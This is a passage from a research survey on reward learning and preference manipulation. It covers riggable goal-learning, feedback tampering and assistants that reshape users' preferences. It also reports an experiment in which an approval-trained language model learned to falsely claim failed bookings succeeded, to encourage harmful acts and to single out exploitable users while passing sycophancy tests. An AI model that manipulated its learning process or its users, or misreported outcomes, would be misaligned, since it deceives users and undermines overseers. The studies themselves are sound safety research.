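*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the same equivalence more simply with a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own verdict. The child's possible experiences have the same probabilities as before, but now there is only one opinion to learn about. The two cases differ once the child finds a diary. The ghost's diary changes what the child expects from both parents equally. But if the mother's diary raises her chance of saying "banker" to 80% while the father's stays at 50%, asking her is worth 8.2 on average and asking him 5.5, so the process becomes riggable. A process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable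 is unriggable only because of a coincidence in the agent's beliefs, which almost any new information can end.

An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a proper learning process, although half the time the AI will conclude the opposite of the truth. Working out which guard is honest and then asking that one is riggable, even though it seems far more sensible. If death is easier to provide and the honest guard will probably say "cake", the AI can avoid asking by stopping just short of certainty about who is honest.

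### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can also manipulate some unriggable processes, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent may reverse its goal so that it gets the reward if its side loses.

The chance that the agent's goal will be a win for white is one half whether or not it reverses, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent reverses, it always ends up wanting its own side to lose, and it does reverse because losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Reversing leaves the average goal unchanged but pairs each goal with the situation where it is easiest to achieve.

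Rohin Shah describes a more ordinary version in the Alignment Newsletter. A student could manipulate a teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. This would not change the proportion of early deadlines, so an observer who checked only that proportion would find nothing wrong.

### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable processes can have stranger results. Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever goal turns out to be right.

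| | Reward under the banker goal | Reward under the doctor goal | Goal the child learns | Reward the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point under either goal, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Shah's student does the same. Starting work today would be best whatever the deadline, but the student spends today persuading the teacher to postpone it.

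They prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way. A relabelling replaces the reward functions but doesn't change whom the agent can ask or which answer leads to which goal. It must also preserve mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two old goals becomes a half-and-half mixture of the goals that replace them. For example, subtracting 1 from the reward for both careers whenever the child asks the mother is a relabelling of this kind.

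The theorem doesn't imply that every agent with a riggable learning process will sacrifice reward with certainty. In the original example, where there is no penalty for asking the mother, the child gives up nothing under either goal. But designers can't rely on a riggable process to prevent such behavior, since whether it happens depends on which rewards they happen to choose. An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, however the rewards are relabelled.

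### Three questions in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a version of the career problem in a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. Until then, its reward is an equal mixture of the rewards under the two goals.

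They compared this ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated her answer as correct when scoring both. They trained each agent with Q-learning, running it 1,000 times in each setting.

| What the parents may say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its own estimate | Scored by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
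| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the mother always says "banker". An agent that has learned its surroundings can predict this, so the question is pointless. But only an answer the agent has heard can settle its goal, so it takes four extra turns to get one, while the counterfactual agent goes straight for the money.

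In the second setting, the ordinary agent avoids asking. If it asked the father, it would have to collect the stethoscope, for a total of 0.7. By not asking, it keeps half of the banker goal, so it values the money at half of 10, less 0.1 for the turn, or 4.9. Both parents would have given it the doctor goal, under which the money is worth nothing.

In the third setting, the agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, which is half the time, it averages 5.2. When they disagree, it collects the wrong item and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. This process is unriggable, so the agent isn't pushing toward either career. But nobody could tell from its own estimate of 5.2 that it often pursues the wrong goal.

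The "true" scores depend on the researchers' decision to trust the mother. If they had trusted the father instead, the 2.45 would have been 5.2, and the 9.5 in the first setting would have been −0.5. The agents also had only 36 states to learn about, far fewer than a real system would face.

### One definite goal from two parents who disagree

In the first gridworld setting, the parents disagree, yet the agent ends with a single goal that fits its evidence perfectly, because that evidence is only one answer. Neither parent's preferences have changed, both would express them honestly, and nobody has dropped out of the data. Of the five ways measured consistency can rise, this is the choice of questions, extended to include the choice of whom to ask.

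Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, since the mother would say "banker" every time. Asking the father as well would reveal it, but the learning rule ignores any answer after the first. Another test is to swap the rewards. If the doctor goal were worth 10 and the banker goal 1, the agent would ask the father instead. An honest learner might reasonably take more care when more is at stake, but swapping the rewards gives it no reason to switch advisers. Unlike most of the tests for recommenders, this one needs no record of what anyone wanted beforehand, but it does require access to the agent and the ability to rerun it.

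Choosing whom to ask can also be sensible. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) designed an agent that decides when to ask for feedback and which teacher to ask. Teachers differ in cost and in how reliably they choose the option they value more. In one test, an agent learning which conferences publish the most relevant papers could consult three professors: one who answered at random, one who was only slightly better, and one who was almost always right when the difference was clear. Agents that chose when and whom to ask did better than those that collected feedback on a fixed schedule.

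That agent has no reason to seek out a flattering teacher, because its reward comes from the hidden utilities of the items it obtains, and the teachers' answers only help it estimate those utilities. But the design assumes that all the teachers share one set of utilities, so any disagreement must be somebody's mistake. The two parents don't share one set. Freedman and colleagues leave differing values to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They report that annotators and researchers in several well-known RLHF projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Comparisons alone rarely show how much of that disagreement came from error rather than differing values.

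### The answer the agent would have heard

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to introduce their remedy. An agent told to maximize the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. But if the goal is what someone would have written had the designers never switched the agent on, writing its own message gains it nothing, because that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

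The same idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers pick a default policy π and define

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

This method sets the agent's goal in each possible world to whatever the original process would have concluded from the records that the default policy would have produced there. The agent's actions can't change its goal, which depends only on the world. The counterfactual agent in the gridworld had a default policy of walking east until it reached the mother.

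This moves the choice of parent from the agent to the designers, who have to make it in advance. As with choosing a baseline for preference change, a poor default gives a poor goal, and the mathematics doesn't determine which default is good. The agent must also be able to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Armstrong and colleagues point out that someone has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, a problem they leave unsolved.

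The other drawback is that an unriggable learning process is hard to correct. If people can modify the process while it is running, it will "almost certainly be riggable", according to Armstrong and colleagues, since the agent can affect whether and how they modify it. Yet the main attraction of learning a reward function online was the chance to correct mistakes along the way. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to adjust. The counterfactual version also ignores changes of mind that people might endorse. If the agent's work taught the mother something that led her to recommend medicine, her new answer wouldn't count, because she wouldn't have given it under the default policy.

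The idea is fairly easy to apply to systems that answer questions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier proposal by Armstrong in which people read only a random selection of the answers, and the system is scored only on the rest. This removes the system's incentive to choose answers for the effect they would have on the world if someone read them.

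### The expert and the fool

Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for improper influence on the feedback that trains a reward function. Armstrong and colleagues describe a riggable process as akin to one that gives the agent an incentive to tamper with feedback. In Everitt's example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user values each kind of object at +1 or −1, chosen at random. The agent can ask an expert, who reports the values correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. The agent's reward model treats the answer as correct in either case.

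Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach. After asking the expert, the agent collects only what the user wants, which is worth 1 on average. After asking the fool, it collects both and records a reward of 2, but the average value to the user is 0. The same incentive could lead an agent to ask an honest user leading questions. Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that can collect rocks more easily than diamonds and tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife.

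With the expert and the fool, unlike the parents, it is clear who is right, so another remedy is possible. The agent can treat feedback as evidence about the user's actual values. It knows that the fool approves of everything, so it learns nothing from the fool's approval and has no reason to seek it. The difficulty is the likelihood function, which specifies how probable each piece of feedback is, given the user's values and the circumstances. The agent can't learn this function from data because it never observes the values, so the designers have to supply it. If they wrongly gave the two advisers equal credibility, the agent might ask both and average their answers.

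The counterfactual remedy requires less of the designers here. If the default policy stays in the left half of the map, where the agent can reach only the expert, even a gullible reward model will get correct feedback. The designers then need a default policy they know to be safe. A simpler alternative is an agent that maximizes its current estimate of the reward as if that estimate would never change. This agent gains nothing by seeking or avoiding feedback, but it might accidentally destroy the user's means of giving it.

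*Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* translates between the two frameworks and finds that they largely match. It also explains why a naive learner would visit the fool. For the agent, the user's real reward function is only another part of the environment, and the agent's reward comes from whatever its estimation rule produces.

Shah blames that rule. Suppose a robot concludes that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats, and finds apples easier to grasp than bananas. It can throw away the bananas, watch her eat an apple, and "infer" that she likes apples. The robot would earn reward this way whatever Alice prefers, and Shah thinks most current reward-learning systems would allow something similar if their optimizers were powerful enough. Shah favors assistance games, in which the agent is trained to maximize the person's actual reward without ever seeing it, so good information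 is useful to the agent. Shah acknowledges that this can also go wrong if the prior or the update rule is mistaken. Everitt's likelihood function has the same problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behavior alone can't solve it.

### Learners that can't be rigged, and people who can

Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), doubts that uninfluenceability provides the protection its name suggests. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Holtman considers an agent whose reward function always measures how much its human teacher smiles. No action can change that goal, so the learning process meets the definition of uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Holtman concludes that a useful definition would have to separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

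The objection is correct, but Armstrong and colleagues set out to judge learning processes, and in Holtman's example there is nothing left to learn. The designers chose a bad goal at the start. The example does show that an agent can still have a reason to manipulate people when its goal is independent of its actions, since the goal may reward manipulation.

Path-specific objectives offer one way to include the teacher. Farquhar and colleagues show that counterfactual reward learning is a special case of their method, in which the delicate part of the world is the agent's own reward function. If designers treated the teacher's state of mind as delicate too, the agent would get no credit for smiles it produced by changing the teacher's mood, though it could still affect the teacher by accident.

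*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies the word "uninfluenceable" to the person's reward function, which can change over time. The reward function is uninfluenceable if it would develop in the same way whatever policy the AI followed, including doing nothing. The parents in the career example meet this condition because no question changes what either of them wants, but the child can still rig the outcome. Holtman's agent can't rig its goal, but its drugs might well change what the teacher wants.

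## Assistants that can change the person they serve

If an assistant can change what a person wants, its designers have to decide whether it should serve the earlier preferences or the later ones. Suppose Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels fine about it. Carroll, Foote, Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan give this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and set out a mathematical framework for such cases.

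### Decision processes with changing rewards

Engineers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, and H is the horizon. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds Θ, the set of mental states the person could be in:

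M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

Each mental state θ covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, and has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action a can change the person as well as the outside world. Any reward function can score any step, even one that happens while the person is in a different mental state. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

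In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the assistant's actions like this:

| | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Assistant shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the assistant maximizes moment-by-moment approval, with Bob scoring each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first step, when Bob still has his original preferences, and 100 on every later step.

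| Steps | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onward, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Original Bob would have scored those ten steps at −1,000.

An alternative is to score everything by the person's initial reward function. The assistant then doesn't try to change the original Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gets the assistant, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will convert him back against his current wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because if the assistant has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one. His answers would be consistent, and a preference learner would fit them well.

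An assistant can also hold people back while it is still learning about them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adjust to changing circumstances while personal assistants pull them toward a record of their past values. At each step, a person closes a fraction w of the gap between their values and the ones their circumstances favor. The assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its record and the person, and pulls the person a fraction α of the way back toward that record. If circumstances move steadily at speed v, and other influences are left out, the equations imply that

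person's lag behind circumstances = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ),

assistant's error about the person = v/λ.

If α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles the person's lag. If λ is 0.02 instead, the lag is six times what it would be without the assistant. But α doesn't appear in the second formula, so the assistant's error is the same whether or not it influences the person. A company that checked only how accurately its assistants modeled their users would miss the added lag. This result is about equations and simulations, and Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that people ought to adopt whatever values their circumstances favor.

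### Eight objectives

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have. Besides Bob, they consider Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. With an assistant's encouragement he would become one and then hate it. They also consider a reader who enjoys a site's clickbait at first but then becomes disillusioned with everything the site recommends.

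| Objective | Who scores each step | Original Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converted | Left alone | Gets clickbait only on the last step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry | Gets news |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Gets clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Gets clickbait |
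| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the assistant mustn't alter how they change | Left alone | Left alone | Gets news |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Gets clickbait at first |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Left alone | Left alone | Gets news |

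Final reward gives the assistant even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because their objections along the way don't count. The assistant would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, since converted Bob would score that step at 100. RLHF resembles this objective in that raters judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a high score by flattering raters or hiding information from them, as long as it has won them over by the time they choose.

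Derek's case shows why initial reward can cause change as well as prevent it. By his present standards, the best outcome is a life as a poet, but becoming one changes those standards. He then scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It is similar to the penalty on preference shifts and the path-specific objectives discussed earlier. Natural shifts reward also rules out helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

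Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence, which leaves inaction as the only permitted policy in most of the paper's examples. A privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right version of the person, but they have to make that choice themselves. Even then, the assistant may move the person away from the chosen version, as it does with ambitious Derek.

The last objective permits influence if every version of the person agrees that it is worthwhile. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

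EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by R_θ. ParetoUD then selects a policy from this group that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Original Bob would object to even one conspiracy theory, so the assistant must do nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing that all versions would accept, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

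ParetoUD can still permit unpleasant influence. In an example from an appendix, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But the score he gives his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and has missed a higher target.

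### How far ahead the assistant plans

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a short horizon protects people. Krueger and colleagues favored short horizons, while others described influence that is rewarded immediately. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes influence that takes many steps possible, and it allows time for influence that initially lowers reward to raise it later. It can also discourage influence by making delayed harms count, such as a reader's loss of trust after too much clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

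They prove a general result about the second effect for cases with two reward functions, where an action can permanently change the person. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then causing the change is optimal for a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon.

As the horizon grows, influence can also become worthwhile and then stop being so. In one of their examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one step, the assistant can't complete the change. With two to five steps it can, but leaving the person alone gives a higher total reward. Influence gives the higher total with six to 15 steps, but not from 16 steps onward. A designer who tested only horizons of five and 20 steps would find no incentive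 to influence the person at either, and could miss the incentive between them.

### The same numbers with a different story

A designer can't determine from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energized Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers, so no formula that uses only the numbers can support the view that the trainer should nudge Diana but the assistant should leave Bob alone.

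One objection is that the description leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on missing information, but they doubt that designers could ever elicit and represent everything relevant. The framework also has no direct way to record what people think about changes in their own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, likewise concludes that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

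Real assistants can influence people in the opposite direction from Bob's assistant. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and co-authors in which brief dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. An assistant that served only a conspiracy theorist's initial wishes might never start such a conversation.

Bob's totals are also questionable, because adding −100 from one Bob to 100 from the other assumes that both use the same scale. Original Bob could protect himself by scoring his conversion at −1,000. Converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and nothing in the framework would stop the two from escalating further.

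Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what an assistant should optimize when preferences change. Designers will have to either build systems so cautious that they seldom act or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. This is only partly reassuring, because companies may train chatbots to do whatever wins the most approval, and people don't usually learn to help their friends that way.

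### Training on approval from simulated users

Chatbot companies have a commercial reason to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this might do by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward answers with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

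They used about 128,000 opening prompts across four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to report a successful booking or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were undecided about a harmful act but would enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
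- In political conversations, users approved of agreement. The model learned to endorse even extreme views.

The model had been through safety training and at first rarely behaved harmfully, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its average behavior would look good, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not change after this training.

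The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material. This barely reduced the harmful encouragement, but it improved the test scores. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

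Approval rose for different reasons in these settings. The therapy and political users already wanted encouragement or agreement, so the model got better at predicting what they would reward without changing their preferences. The booking users still wanted a ticket and gave a thumbs-up because they had false information. The advice setting was the only one where higher approval depended on changing what users did. Training covered conversations of just one or two turns, and experiments with up to ten turns were too unstable to show whether longer planning made manipulation worse.

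The results show that this training procedure can find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, if such users exist. The results can't show how common these users are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward such answers.

### What real people reward

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real users with simulated ones. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. They used the old ratings to train one version of Llama 3.1 on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also adapted to each individual. Participants then talked to both versions, the original model and a model prompted with information about the participant, without knowing which was which.

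People preferred the two models trained on ratings, but adapting to the individual added little. Both models were wordier and more sycophantic than the original, and more likely to build a relationship with the user. Real people had supplied the ratings, so these traits did not come from simulated preferences.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each of the 530 participants in the same experiment. As a group, the simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the participants did. But they predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own repeated judgments did, chose different topics, and behaved differently as conversations went on. Simulations may therefore be a fair guide to which chatbot people will like on average. They are much weaker evidence about which individuals a chatbot could exploit or how a long conversation would change someone, the questions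 Williams and colleagues most wanted to answer.

Ratings from ordinary use support part of their concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering, which roughly means they could weaken the user's own judgment. Among conversations that users rated, the flagged ones had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained on such ratings would reward those conversations, though the comparison doesn't show that users liked them for their disempowering content.

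Early approval can also be a poor guide to later approval. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided building a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

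Yet people who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and the gap widened over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, though the researchers found no benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". A designer who measured intentions to return would conclude that the warmer versions were serving people increasingly well, but would conclude the opposite from measuring enjoyment.

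### Whether conversations move preferences toward AI

A chat assistant can shift a single choice when its operator tells it to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose products with the help of an assistant that favored sponsored ones. All four chat versions raised the share of sponsored choices above the baseline, including one that only ranked those products higher. Active persuasion had a much larger effect than ranking. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its persuasive intent, the effect was smaller, but 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored product. Results were similar across the five models. Because the researchers instructed the models to promote the products, the experiment doesn't show what approval training would lead assistants to do.

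Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked for changes in what people want from later conversations. In two experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

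Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. The numbers in each group allow a comparison with what the same people had chosen beforehand:

| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI before the conversation | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Would choose an AI next time | 70.1% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again. Talking to the AI hardly changed the overall share of people choosing AI. Compared with what they had expected, people who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgmental, and people who talked to the AI found it more supportive. They may have learned what each partner was like without changing what they wanted from a conversation.

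A longer trial, run with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a move toward AI. Shi and colleagues analyzed 981 people whom they had asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The change depended on what the researchers had randomly assigned them to talk about:

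| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups started at different levels, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for initial preferences. Daily use alone can't explain the rise, because people who discussed non-personal topics showed no rise. Dropout may have exaggerated it, since those of the 2,539 people enrolled who disliked the conversations had more reason to stop. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI afterwards, but the researchers didn't assign that behavior at random, and people who were already growing to like the chatbot may have prompted it.

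The shift toward AI did not make these people more predictable as a group. A guess that a participant wouldn't choose an AI would have been right 74.6% of the time before the trial and 68.1% afterwards. A company could gain from such a change without getting better at forecasting its users. It would need to know more about each person to say whether individuals had become easier to predict.

The trial relied on what people said they would choose and didn't record whom they turned to. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) propose a related hypothesis, that a user's next prompt partly reflects the assistant's earlier replies. If it is right, a chatbot that learns from its users' requests is learning partly from its own past answers, just as a film site learns partly from its own forecasts when members' ratings drift toward them. Conversation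 logs alone couldn't establish this, because someone who keeps returning to a subject may have been interested in it all along. Researchers would have to vary the replies at random and see whether later requests changed.

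## Training and selecting raters to fit the preference model

Companies that train chatbots on human comparisons decide how to instruct their raters and whose answers to keep. Either decision can make the answers fit the company's preference model more closely without changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to bring people's answers closer to a preference model, whereas researchers usually look for a better model when the fit is poor. They argue that some gap will remain whatever model researchers choose, and that even a perfect description of how people choose might be too hard for an algorithm to use.

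### Two ways to judge a path

Their experiments concern tasks with many steps, in which raters compare two short stretches of behavior, such as two routes a delivery van might take. The preference model has to specify what makes one stretch better than another. The most common model uses partial return, which is the total reward collected along the way. An alternative uses regret, which is the amount lost through poor decisions:

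regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected so far + best total possible from here on).

Both models use the logit rule to predict raters' choices. One predicts that raters become more likely to choose a path as its partial return rises, and the other predicts that they become more likely to choose it as its regret falls.

In the paper's example, a van loses 1 for each move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the trip. Suppose the goal is six moves away, so the best possible total is 44, and raters see three moves from each of two paths. One path heads straight for the goal, while the other heads directly away from it and ends on a coin.

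| | Toward the goal | Away, to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected so far | −3 | −2 |
| Best total possible from here on | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |
| Chance that a rater prefers it, by partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Chance that a rater prefers it, by regret | over 99% | under 1% |

An algorithm that assumes partial return will misinterpret the choices of raters who are thinking about the goal. If they keep choosing the first path, it may infer that they dislike coins. The problem is currently rare for chatbots because most chatbot training compares single responses, where the difference between the preference models largely disappears. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the problem to matter more as companies train language models on longer tasks.

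### Showing, teaching and rewording

Participants first learned a delivery game on a grid, including all its rewards. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, which ended the trip. Participants then compared pairs of paths under one of three interventions or in a control group.

In the first intervention, the researchers displayed a number beside each path without telling people to use it. After exclusions, 39 people saw partial return, 43 saw regret and 42 saw neither. The researchers treated this as a proof of concept because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the reward function.

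The second intervention taught people a rule. Each group had ten people, and each person compared 50 pairs. Trainees first learned to calculate the statistic and compared six practice pairs in their own way. The researchers then explained the rule and, for six more pairs, told trainees whether their preferences were correct. Finally, they warned trainees against using the rival rule and gave the same kind of feedback on another six pairs.

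The third intervention changed only the question, and each group had nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage regret. The researchers chose these last two wordings by a ranked-choice vote among themselves.

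In a follow-up, new participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then compared paths in a space game that looked different and had different rewards. The table shows how often people chose the path that the target model ranked higher:

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the statistic | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
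| Showing the statistic | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

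All six increases are statistically significant. In every experiment, the control group's choices matched the regret model more often than the partial return model, even though most algorithms assume partial return.

Regret training didn't carry over to the space game. The regret trainees found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return trainees, and they rated their ability to calculate the statistic lower (4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0). The researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired them out. The control group already matched regret fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

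Rewording can also push people toward a model the designers didn't intend. In a version of the game with random teleportation, regret differs from a third model, change in expected return, which credits a path for ending in a good position even if it got there by luck. To encourage this third model, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly toward regret but not toward the third model.

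### A better fit with a worse result

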